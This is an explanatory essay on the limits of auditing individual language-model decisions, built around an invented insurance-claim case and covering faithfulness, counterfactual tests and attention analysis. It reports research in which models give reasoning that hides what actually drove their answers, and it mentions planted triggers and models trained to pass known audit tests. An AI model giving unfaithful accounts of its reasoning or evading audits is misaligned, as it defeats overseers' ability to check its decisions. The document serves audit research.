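# Limits of attention and activation analysis for auditing model decisions

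## What an audit of a model's decision has to establish

An audit of an AI system systematically checks it against criteria set beforehand, such as a law, an industry standard or the developer's own claims. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines an audit in roughly these terms and lists several laws that already require one. New York City, for instance, requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. Such audits measure averages over many people. The auditor of a single decision wants to know why a model decided a particular application or claim one way rather than the other, and whether it followed the rules in doing so.

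Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue a given text, can make such decisions. Because a computer carries out every step, an auditor with enough access can record every number that went into the answer, which isn't possible with a human clerk. This should help the audit, but the auditor can prove less from the record than its completeness suggests.

### An invented insurer

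In an invented example, an insurer runs a language model over incoming claims, and the model answers each one with PAY or REVIEW. PAY releases the money, while REVIEW sends the claim to a human adjuster and delays it by several weeks. For each claim, the model receives a source input, meaning the text and records it decides from. Here these are the claim form, the invoices and the medical letters. The auditor checks the decisions against the insurer's policy, a written rule on what the model may use or do. Under this policy, a claim goes to review if it exceeds 10,000 euros or if its documents contradict each other, and the model must not use a claimant's mental-health history.

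Ms Brandt claimed 4,200 euros for a back injury. Her doctor mentions in one of the letters that she was treated for depression six years ago. The model answered REVIEW, she complained, and the insurer hired an auditor. The auditor is not allowed to read the claim files because they contain the information the policy protects.

### From tokens to a decision

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design in a way that suits auditing, because it tracks where information is and how it moves. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. Each layer (GPT-3 has 96) computes something from the stream and adds the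 result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the earlier layers have added.

A layer has attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP, which works on each position separately. At each position, a head uses a formula that compares positions to assign attention weights, which sum to 1, to that position and the ones before it. It mixes the information it extracts from those positions in proportion to the weights and adds the result to the stream. One set of learned numbers determines which positions a head draws from, and another determines what information it moves. Since only attention heads move information between positions, the sentence about Ms Brandt's depression can affect the decision, which the model produces at the end of the file, only through them.

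At the last position the model multiplies the final stream by one more table of learned numbers and obtains a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If only the two permitted answers have any real chance, the gap between their logits fixes the probability:

p(REVIEW) = 1 / (1 + e^−(z_REVIEW − z_PAY))

If the logits for Ms Brandt's file are 4.1 for REVIEW and 3.3 for PAY, the gap is 0.8 and the probability of REVIEW is 0.69. A system that always takes the top score would print REVIEW, while one that samples from the probabilities would print PAY about three times in ten on the same file.

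Whoever runs the model can record the output text, the logits, the attention weights of every head, and the activations, which are the lists of numbers that the model computes at each layer and position. For a model with 96 layers and a residual stream 10,000 numbers wide, a file of 5,000 tokens produces 4.8 billion numbers in the residual stream alone for one claim. These fit on an ordinary disk, but interpreting them is harder than storing them. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the learned parameters to match, and get a model with identical behaviour, so no single entry in the stream has a meaning of its own. Examining larger units does not obviously help. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that both individual neurons and individual attention heads respond to several unrelated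 things.

### Why the model's own account is not enough

A model's written explanation is easier to obtain than a record of its activations. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer (a chain of thought), and any of them will give reasons when asked. The insurer's model might write that the date on the second invoice does not match the treatment plan, and an adjuster would find that convincing.

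In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real grounds. An unfaithful explanation may then do the most harm when it is plausible, because nobody would trust a clumsy one.

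People also can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system decided.

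*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) breaks faithfulness down further into three conditions: the stated steps must matter, so that negating one would disturb the answer; the answer must depend on those steps and not on some other cause; and the account must include every critical cause. The paper adds soundness, meaning that the reasoning follows the standards of its field, as a less strict requirement, because a model can reason badly and report it honestly. Written reasoning often fails these conditions. The paper cites an experiment in which Chen and colleagues put an answer in the prompt as a hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. These models date from early 2025, and the paper notes other researchers' warning that hint tests can overstate the problem. Still, the doctor's remark about depression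 in Ms Brandt's file is similar to the hint in those prompts, and the auditor has no reason to assume that the model would mention it.

People make the assumption anyway. Barez and colleagues sorted 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods and estimate that 21.7% rest a central claim on the written reasoning being a true account. (GPT-4o did the sorting, from excerpts, so the figure is rough.)

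No explanation can be expected to be perfectly faithful, because explanations simplify and so will differ somewhere from the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want faithfulness judged by degree instead of as a yes or no, but how to measure the degree is unsettled. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers use proxy tests that rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary by task and model. It therefore matters what an auditor wants the explanation to support.

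### Five different claims

In Ms Brandt's case the auditor might have to support any of these:

1. Representation: while the model processed her file, its activations carried the fact that she had been treated for depression.
2. Influence: that fact changed the answer from PAY to REVIEW.
3. Non-use: that fact played no part in the answer.
4. Rule-following: the model reached its answer by applying the insurer's rule about large amounts and contradictory documents.
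5. Provenance: this version of the model produced this answer from this file.

It is easy to confuse these, especially to mistake representation for influence. Because the letter is in the file, we should expect the activations to carry some trace of it even if the letter did not affect the decision. Similarly, a human adjuster who reads the letter knows about the depression but may still decide on the invoices alone.

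Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, explain the gap with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. The lowest rung covers associations, such as a classifier being able to read the diagnosis off the activations. They argue that this shows only that the diagnosis is "decodable", not that the model "represents" it, so the first claim on the list needs more than a successful classifier. The middle rung covers interventions, such as finding that changing the activations changes how often the model answers REVIEW across the files tested. The top rung covers counterfactuals about a single case, such as the claim that a different activation would have produced PAY for this file. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next rung up. Ms Brandt's complaint belongs on the top rung, and Joshi and colleagues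 find that interpretability methods mostly provide evidence from the lower two.

Rule-following is a separate problem because a model can give the answer that a rule requires without applying the rule. Barez and colleagues cite a case from Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model looked up an approximate sum for numbers of that size and combined it with a separate calculation. It got the right answer, but when asked for its method, it described the schoolbook procedure of carrying the one, which it had not used. An insurer's model could likewise agree with the policy on every claim in a test set while relying on, for example, the length of the file, if the long files were also the contradictory ones. The agreement would last only as long as that correlation did.

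An audit can easily fail to establish provenance because vendors update their models. An auditor who queries the system in June may be testing a different model from the one that handled the claim in March. Cen and Alur add that documents about a model cannot substitute for the model itself, because the same training data or training procedure can produce many models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. Evidence about a model therefore has to come from tests on that trained model.

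### Influence takes two runs

Even a complete log of Ms Brandt's run, with every activation and attention weight, would not by itself show the auditor whether the depression mattered, because that depends on what would have happened if the depression had been absent.

Computer security researchers met this problem decades ago, when they wanted to know whether secret inputs to a program leak into its public outputs. The criterion they settled on, noninterference, goes back to Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer in 1982. Write M(r, h) for the model's answer to a file in which h is the mental-health history and r is everything else. Non-use then means:

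M(r, h) = M(r, h′) for every r and every pair h, h′

This condition compares two runs and cannot be restated in terms of one. Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, prove that a breach of it is equivalent to a causal effect. The secret input interferes exactly when changing it, with the other inputs held fixed, can change the output. If a model samples its answers, the comparison is between the probabilities of the answers instead. They also cite earlier results that no monitor, a tool that passively watches a system run, can detect such flows. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, gave requirements of this type that name, and Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, states that they cannot be judged from individual executions, only from the relations between several.

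An auditor who has the model's weights as well as the log can compute the other run. A single record can also be enough if it shows that the file contained nothing about mental health when the model received it. Insurers can, and probably should, redact this information, although the remaining facts may still reveal the diagnosis.

The formula also shows why non-use is harder to establish than use. If the model does not sample, one pair of files that differ only in h and receive different answers is enough to prove influence. Proving non-use requires showing that changing h would not alter the answer in any file. If the auditor draws 2,500 files at random, alters the history in each and sees no answer change, the usual 95% bound still allows changes in about 0.12% of files, or up to about 1,200 claims a year for an insurer that handles a million.

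Auditors face a stricter limit when they cannot reset the system between trials, as when they test a live service that remembers earlier queries. Tschantz and colleagues prove that in this setting no method based on inputs and outputs alone can establish with certainty that the system used the secret, or that it did not. An outside observer cannot distinguish a system that responded to the secret from one that would have produced the same outputs whatever it received. Repeated randomised trials can detect use with a known chance of error, but Tschantz and colleagues left the detection of non-use to future work.

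Someone has to decide what an audit should conclude when the evidence is inconclusive, and examining the model can't settle that. Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the default hypothesis serves as a legal presumption and the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to overturn it. The 2,500 unchanged answers clear the insurer if the law presumes it complied, but they may not be enough if the insurer has to show compliance.

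### The test that internal evidence has to beat

The definition of influence also provides a way to test for it. An auditor makes a counterfactual input, which is a copy of the file changed in one respect, then runs the model on both versions and compares the decisions. This test requires no theory of what happens inside the model, and internal evidence is useful only where it adds something to the test's result.

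In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran this test on seven models from 2025, using 2,500 loan applications, 1,336 résumés paired with job descriptions, and 1,500 university applications. A language model looked at 30 of the inputs for each task and proposed attributes that might sway a decision. For each attribute, software wrote two versions of every tested input, one that emphasized the attribute and one that removed or reversed it. The researchers dropped any attribute that the tested model had cited as a reason in more than 30% of the pairs where its decision flipped. They then applied McNemar's test to the remaining attributes, which checks whether flips in one direction outnumber flips in the other by more than chance would allow.

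In one pair from the loan task, the applications differed only by a sentence about religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and rejected the other. Its reasoning never mentioned religion. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one case and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Across all 2,500 applications, the model approved the minority-religion versions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of roughly 92 loans. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. The probability of a result this lopsided arising by chance was below one in a million. The evidence is weaker for about a third of the attributes that the method flagged, because their 95% confidence intervals include zero. The automatic edits also produced some odd applicants, such as a Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation, and a model may react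 to the oddity.

In Ms Brandt's case, an auditor can test whether the doctor's remark influenced the decision by deleting it and running the file again. If the answer changes to PAY, and stays PAY over several runs in case the model samples, the influence claim is almost proved and the auditor doesn't need to examine activations.

If the answer stays REVIEW, the logits are still worth checking. Suppose the gap falls from 0.8 to 0.3, which lowers the probability of REVIEW from 0.69 to 0.57. The remark changed the score but not the top answer. This violates a policy that forbids any use of mental-health history, and an auditor who sees only the two output words will miss it.

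McNemar's test can also miss effects that run in opposite directions. If the history pushes fifty claimants towards review and fifty others towards payment, the flips cancel and the test detects no effect, although the model used forbidden information in a hundred cases. An auditor can catch this by running identical files twice to measure how often answers flip by chance, then comparing that rate with the flip rate between files that differ only in the history. Tschantz and colleagues describe a study of online advertising that used the same method, in which the researchers posed as one user twice and as a slightly different user once.

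### What editing the input misses

Some failures occur only under rare conditions. The insurer's model might count a psychiatric history against claimants only when the bill comes from one clinic, either because of a quirk in its training data or because somebody planted the behaviour. A random sample of files may never include a claimant with a psychiatric history and a bill from that clinic. The method of Arcuschin and colleagues has a related limit, since it tests only the attributes that a language model proposes.

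Proxies are the more common problem. In 2012 the American retailer Target drew criticism for predicting from shopping histories which customers were pregnant and marketing baby products to them. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) start from that case in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*. They define proxy use as a program computing an intermediate result that is strongly associated with the protected fact and has a causal influence on the output. Ms Brandt's file, for example, may list a prescription for an antidepressant. If an auditor deletes the doctor's remark, the model can still infer her depression from the prescription and give the same answer, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that her depression did not affect the decision.

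The auditor could also delete the prescription, but a change in the answer would then be ambiguous, because prescriptions also bear on cost and on whether the documents agree. Datta and colleagues construct a harder case, in which the retailer also advertises baby products to people who are not pregnant and will never see the advertisements. Pregnancy and advertising are then unrelated overall, but the retailer still bases some of its decisions on inferred pregnancy. They conclude that an auditor has to look inside the program for the intermediate result. Their detection method does this for decision trees, linear models and random forests, where the intermediate results can be read in the program text. A transformer's intermediate results can't be read this way. Datta and colleagues also leave it to human judgement whether a given proxy is improper. The insurer's policy forbids only "mental-health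 history", so someone would have to make the same judgement about prescriptions.

### How much access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort audits by what the auditor can reach.

| Access | What the auditor gets | In the insurer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Chooses inputs, sees outputs | Edited files and the answers to them |
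| Grey-box | Also some internals, such as probabilities or activations | The gap between PAY and REVIEW, activations from some layers |
| White-box | All weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to retrain | Interventions on any part of the model |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, internal test results | Past claims decisions from which the model learned |

They argue that an audit should not stop at the first row. There are too many possible inputs to cover, so auditors test what occurs to them and miss failures such as planted triggers. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the flaw. Explanations based only on inputs and outputs are often misleading, and no finite number of queries gives a guarantee without further assumptions. Access to internals allows stronger attacks on the model, because gradients show in which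 direction to change an input. It also gives auditors a second way to argue that a failure is absent.

To illustrate that second way, they describe an auditor who worries that a model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal representations whether a user had said they were conservative or liberal, this would be stronger evidence against the worry than any number of sample answers. The argument is sound, but it is hard to apply to Ms Brandt's case because her doctor states her diagnosis outright. A classifier would probably find the diagnosis in the representations, but that would not show whether it influenced the decision. The approach is more promising for a redacted file, where the question is whether the model has inferred the diagnosis from the prescription. Even there, one classifier's failure does not show that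 every classifier would fail.

Casper and colleagues are largely persuasive that auditors with deeper access to a model find more faults. They are less persuasive about explaining single decisions, and they acknowledge that the interpretability methods are imperfect and that thorough analysis has yet to scale.

Later the same year, Cen and Alur argued that black-box access is the necessary minimum. Its results are definitely about the trained model, the same test works on any design, and it takes little enough effort to repeat. They doubt that audits tailored to each system's internals can be run widely. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Cen and Alur grant that black-box access is sometimes insufficient, and Casper and colleagues never propose giving it up. They differ mostly on how far the extra evidence from fuller access justifies the effort of getting it. Both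 papers put little weight on training data alone. If the insurer's past decisions penalised psychiatric patients, that would be a reason to suspect its model, but it would prove nothing about the model's decision on Ms Brandt.

Outside auditors rarely get to choose their level of access to a model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators of the leading models often have only black-box access, and days rather than weeks to work. They interpret the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as already accepting black-box access as "best practice" and counting full access to internals as "more innovative". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party access to internals as highly limited and dependent on the developer's discretion. Some compromises would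 give auditors partial or controlled access. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, list several interpretability techniques that an evaluator could apply with information from selected layers only. Casper and colleagues describe letting auditors run any analysis they like on the developer's machines without being able to copy the model.

All of these levels concern access to the model, but the insurer's auditor faces a restriction on access to the data. The auditor could have every weight and still not be allowed to open Ms Brandt's file. Even the simple test of deleting a sentence from the file would then require another person, or a program the auditor can't observe, to find the sentence, delete it and truthfully report the model's answer.

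## Reading attention weights

Someone with permission to read Ms Brandt's file can tell the auditor which token positions hold the doctor's remark about depression. The recorded attention weights then show how much each head attended to those positions. These weights are the easiest part of the log to read, since each is a single number for a pair of tokens. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether the weights show what the model relied on, although they appear to when laid over the text as a heatmap.

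### From a weight to a contribution

A head multiplies the residual stream at each position by three tables of learned numbers, which gives a query, a key and a value. The queries and keys determine the weights, and the values hold the information that the head moves. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, set out the standard formula. If q is the query at the last position of the file and k_t is the key at position t, the weight on position t is:

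α_t = exp(q · k_t / √d) / Σ_s exp(q · k_s / √d)

Here d is the length of the key vectors, and the sum runs over every position the head may draw on. The product q · k_t measures how well query and key match. The exponential makes every weight positive, and dividing by the sum makes them add up to 1 (engineers call this step the softmax). The head then mixes the values v_t in these proportions, and a fourth table, the output projection W_O, converts the mixture to the width of the residual stream:

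output = W_O · Σ_t α_t v_t

The formula for attention weights doesn't include the values. A weight therefore determines how much of a value goes into the head's output, but not how that value affects the answer.

Suppose a head in the last layer gives 0.9 of its attention weight to the invoice total and 0.1 to the word "depression". At full weight, the value from the invoice total would add 0.1 to the gap between the REVIEW and PAY logits, and the value from "depression" would add 5. (The example ignores a rescaling step that most models apply before computing the logits.) The invoice total then contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and "depression" contributes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. A heatmap of the attention weights would highlight the invoice total, even though about 85% of the head's contribution to the gap came from "depression".

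Deleting a token can have a different effect from subtracting its contribution, because the remaining weights must still add up to 1. If the head could not attend to "depression", the invoice total would get all the weight and the head would add 0.1 instead of 0.59. If the head could not attend to the invoice total, it would add 5. The invoice total pushes slightly towards REVIEW, but removing it would push much more strongly towards REVIEW, because its main effect is to take weight away from "depression".

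### The dispute of 2019

Researchers brought attention into language processing in 2014, in recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and keep a running summary at each word. In text classifiers of this kind, an attention layer weighted the summaries, and a final layer classified the text from their weighted sum. Each word therefore had a single weight, and many papers coloured the words by weight and presented the result as the model's reasons. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) set out two conditions that such pictures should meet. The weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

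"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested how closely attention weights agree with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient is how fast the output changes as the word's representation changes, and leave-one-out is how far the output moves when the word is deleted. The paper compared the rankings on film reviews, news articles, tweets, hospital records and several question-answering and inference tasks, using Kendall's τ, which is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones. On long film reviews, attention scored 0.37 against gradients, which means the two rankings put roughly three in ten pairs of words in opposite order. It scored about 0.30 against leave-one-out. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, the agreement with gradients was only 0.08 to 0.13.

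To test whether different attention weights would change a model's prediction, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's weights a hundred times. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by at most 0.01. In both tests, different weights often gave almost the same prediction. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitute weights highlighted "was", but the model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive with either set.

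The exception was the task of recognising diabetes from hospital discharge summaries. Shuffling the attention weights for positive cases changed the predictions considerably, probably because a few words were close to conclusive. A single remark about depression in a claim file could work the same way, but the auditor would first have to know that the model treats the remark as conclusive, which is what the auditor is trying to find out.

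Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test, asking only whether the weights ranked the inputs to the attention layer by importance, rather than the original words. Their models classified questions by topic and reviews by rating. Setting the largest weight to zero and rescaling the rest usually affected the output more than doing the same to a random weight, which is evidence that attention reflects importance. However, in their main set of models, removing the largest weight changed the decision in only about 9 to 14% of documents. This is partly because documents repeat information. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

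They then removed items, starting from the top of the ranking, until the decision flipped. A good ranking should need few removals. In every model whose encoder mixed information between words, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as ranking by attention did. In models that processed each word alone, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Jain and Wallace had found the same pattern. On film reviews, attention's agreement with gradients rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 when they used a simple encoder that processed words separately. Attention seems to identify the right position more often than the right word, and the two differ once positions hold information from elsewhere in the text.

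### The reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the weak correlations but objected to the substitute weights. A trained model computes its attention weights using parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from those parameters and chosen new weights for each text separately. An average film review in their data has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 numbers to reproduce a single score, and its success is unsurprising. A proper alternative would be a whole model that produced different weights on every text.

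They proposed four tests. In the simplest, they forced all weights to be equal. This hardly reduced performance on the two news datasets. On one, F1 (which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1) fell from 0.964 to 0.960. The models did not need attention on those datasets, so the datasets are of little use for studying it. They also retrained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary between training runs. The weights varied a lot on diabetes summaries without the diagnosis, which made the substitute weights for those cases look less remarkable.

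Next they trained the rival model, rewarding it for matching the original's predictions while moving its weights away. It worked, though the weights could not move as far as in the text-by-text search. To check whether the rival's weights were as good as the originals, they handed both to a simpler model that saw each word without its neighbours and had to classify the text using the weights supplied. Its F1 scores were:

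| Weights supplied to the simpler model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the rival model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Except on anaemia, the original weights were clearly more useful than the rival's. So trained attention does pick out informative words, at least on average over a dataset. This is of limited help to an auditor, because weights that are useful over thousands of reviews can still be misleading about a single review.

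The rival model is also weaker evidence against attention as an explanation than it appears. It has different parameters, so it may reach the same answers in a different way, and a faithful explanation of it should then look different too. It does show that nobody can infer a model's attention weights from its decisions, or the reverse.

Later experiments narrowed the disagreement. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train the same kind of rival model for question answering and inference, but could not get it to produce different weights. Attention weights seem unusually free to vary when a model sorts a long text into one of two classes, as the insurer's model does.

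Some of this freedom exists because a head can have far more weights than output numbers. If a head mixes 5,000 tokens and each value is 128 numbers long, its output fixes only 128 sums of the 5,000 weights, so many different sets of weights produce exactly the same output. Brunner and colleagues separated the part of the weights that affects the output, which they called effective attention, from the part that cancels out. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) applied a similar separation to original and substitute weights, and found that where the predictions were close, the parts that affect the output were close too. An auditor can make the same separation only with access to the values as well as the weights.

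### What the two sides meant by explanation

*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) surveys the papers that followed and traces much of the disagreement to the word "explanation". Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful explanation, which would identify the inputs responsible for the prediction, and they counted the existence of equally good alternatives against attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention offers "an explanation, not the explanation". Several explanations can coexist if they only need to be plausible. They granted that the alternatives are a real problem for anyone who wants the one true link between input and output.

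Attention does well on plausibility. Bibal and colleagues describe a study in which people judged whether the three most heavily weighted words in each of 200 texts were relevant to the prediction, and the judges agreed closely. For an audit, this is more a reason for caution than for trust, given Jacovi and Goldberg's point about convincing but unfaithful explanations.

The survey also reports that the answer depends on the task. In recurrent models that classify a single text, attention behaved like a simple gate on each word, and changing it had little effect. In translation, in inference between two texts, and in networks built from self-attention, which include transformers, altering the learned weights seriously degraded performance. Attention therefore matters to how a transformer works, but this does not show that one weight explains one decision. Bibal and colleagues cite a philosophical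 argument by Grimsley and colleagues that weights alone cannot be a causal explanation, because their effect cannot be isolated from the rest of the model.

### What the weights leave out in a single layer

The mathematics is simplest for a model with one attention layer, which Lopardo and colleagues analysed exactly. For one head, if w is the final layer that turns the head's mixture into a score, the gradient of the score with respect to token t is:

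α_t · [ W_Vᵀw + (1/√d) · w·(v_t − v̄) · W_Kᵀq ]

W_V and W_K are the tables that produce values and keys, and v̄ is the weighted average of all the values. The first term in the brackets is the effect of changing what the token contributes, and the second is the effect of changing how much weight it takes from other tokens. Because α_t multiplies both terms, gradients and attention tend to correlate somewhat, as Jain and Wallace observed. But attention weights omit the bracketed expression, which can be large or small, positive or negative.

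They did the same for LIME, a method that deletes random sets of words, records the model's score each time and fits a linear formula to the results. For long texts, a token's LIME coefficient is approximately

(3/2) · (α_t w·v_t − α′_t w·v′_t)

where the primed quantities belong to the blank token that replaces a deleted word. If later parts of the model ignore a token, so that w·v_t is zero, its weight has no effect on the first term, however large it is. In the insurer's example, LIME would rank "depression" above the invoice total, provided the blank token contributes little.

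Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and deletions reveal more than attention does. That seems right for their model, but the proof for LIME assumes a long text with no repeated tokens. They also warn that approximation errors may build up over many layers.

### Direction, and the correction by length

An attention weight is never negative, so a heatmap can't distinguish a token that pushes towards REVIEW from one that pushes towards PAY. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how often this misleads. They removed the most heavily weighted part of each input and checked whether the model's confidence in its answer fell, as the heatmap implies, or rose. It rose in 31% of restaurant and business reviews, 28% of news articles and 40% of questions about images. Guessing the direction at random would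 be wrong about half the time.

In the insurer's example, this can happen in two ways. The token's value may push against the answer, or the token may push weakly for the answer while keeping weight away from another token that pushes harder for it. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which can be negative, unlike the weight, cut the error rates to 2, 3 and 6%. This kind of correction worked less well on transformers than on the simpler networks, and the errors of nearly every method tested grew with the number of layers.

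Kobayashi and colleagues proposed a different correction, which multiplies each weight by the length of the value vector after the head has transformed it. This fixes the problem in the insurer's example, because "depression" has a small weight but a long vector. But length has no sign either, so a value that lowered the gap by 5 would receive the same score as one that raised it by 5. A long vector that pointed in a direction irrelevant to the decision might also receive that score. Liu and colleagues found that this correction and raw attention performed worst among the general methods on their test.

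### What more layers hide

A head's attention weights must add up to 1, even when it has nothing useful to move. Many heads in trained transformers then put most of their weight on an attention sink, a token with little meaning, often the first one in the text, whose value adds almost nothing to the output. If a head puts 0.95 on a sink and 0.04 on Ms Brandt's diagnosis, the diagnosis looks negligible, although it received most of the weight outside the sink.

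One way to spot a sink is to measure how much a head favours a token whatever the query is. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) splits the pre-softmax attention score into four terms by dividing each query and key into an average and a remainder. One of these terms gives that measure. A token that scores highly on it, and whose value vector has little effect, is probably a sink.

Mixing between positions is harder to deal with. After many layers, the stream at the word "depression" contains information from elsewhere in the file, and information about the depression may have moved to other positions. Suppose an early head copies the diagnosis to the date at the end of the doctor's letter, and a late head draws on that date when the model decides. A heatmap of the late head would highlight the date, without showing that the head was using the diagnosis. This kind of copying is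 common. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that copy the word "Aunt" onto the name that follows it, so that later heads can find the name when "Aunt" appears again.

A large model has thousands of attention heads, and an auditor who wants one heatmap has to combine them. Averaging dilutes specialised heads. If one of 96 heads in a layer gives the diagnosis a weight of 0.9 and the others give it nothing, the average is below 0.01. Taking the largest weight instead gives prominence to any head that concentrates on a token, whether or not that head is useful. Lopardo and colleagues point out that the two methods can produce very different heatmaps for the same decision.

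Combining layers is the purpose of attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020. It multiplies the attention tables of successive layers to estimate how much of each input token reaches the end. In the formula that You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, A is a layer's attention table, l its number, and Ã the combined result:

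Ã(l) = A(l) · Ã(l−1)

Rollout's multiplication sums the weights of all routes between two tokens, so the result doesn't show what each route contributed. Suppose the diagnosis reaches the last position through the letter's date with a combined weight of 0.20 and through an invoice line with 0.06. Rollout gives 0.26 even if the first route raises the REVIEW score and the second lowers it, because it leaves out the value vectors and so has no information about the direction of each route's effect.

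You et al. compared rollout with leave-one-out on BERT, a transformer from 2018, using film reviews. The correlation was 0.08 for short texts and 0.04 for long ones. They also tested two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score backwards among the parts that produced it. A version that treated the attention weights as fixed and sent everything back through the values reached correlations of 0.52 and 0.26. A version that also sent a share through the weights reached 0.22 and 0.25, which suggests that, at least on short texts, the improvement came from following the values.

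These methods also have a weakness, which the paper demonstrates with the product 2 × 3 × 4. The more elaborate of the two versions splits relevance equally at each multiplication. The three factors therefore receive 6, 6 and 12 of the total 24 if the first two are multiplied first, but 12, 6 and 6 if the last two are. As a result, two programs that compute the same function can receive different explanations. Setting any one factor to zero removes all 24, whatever the order. Where possible, an auditor would do better to delete the remark and measure the effect than to estimate it.

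### Why a head attends where it does

Until recently, auditors could see that a head attended to a token but had no general way to find out why. A trained tool called a sparse autoencoder can approximate the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, which are directions that people can often label. The attention score is the product of a query and a key, each computed from the residual stream, so it can be expanded into one term for every pair of features. The largest terms show which features produced the match.

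Kamath and colleagues applied this method to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly with B. An earlier attribution graph (a diagram of estimated influences inside the model) had correctly traced the answer to the letter B in the question, but did not explain why the model chose that option. The feature pairs showed that the relevant heads responded to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B. They tested this by suppressing the feature there and inserting it into a wrong option, which shifted the model's answer.

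Another of their cases is closer to the insurer's policy. When asked whether a banana is yellow, the model used some heads that attend when two statements agree and others that attend when they contradict each other. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from Yes to No. The same heads helped to check a sum. The insurer's model has to detect contradictions between documents. If the auditor found heads of this type comparing the invoice with the treatment plan, those heads would be a promising place to look for evidence that the model applied the rule.

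Two other papers take different approaches to this problem. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) break the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable parts, including some for categories of meaning, and attribute attention scores to those parts. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) look for the features that earlier parts of the model write into a token and that cause a later head to attend to it. Their method would help an auditor who found a head attending to the letter's date and wanted to know what earlier parts of the model had written there.

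*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead describes further training that makes a finished model's attention sparse, and then explains individual attention links by their features. These explanations may be easier to read, but they concern the retrained model, and the auditor needs to explain the model that handled Ms Brandt's claim.

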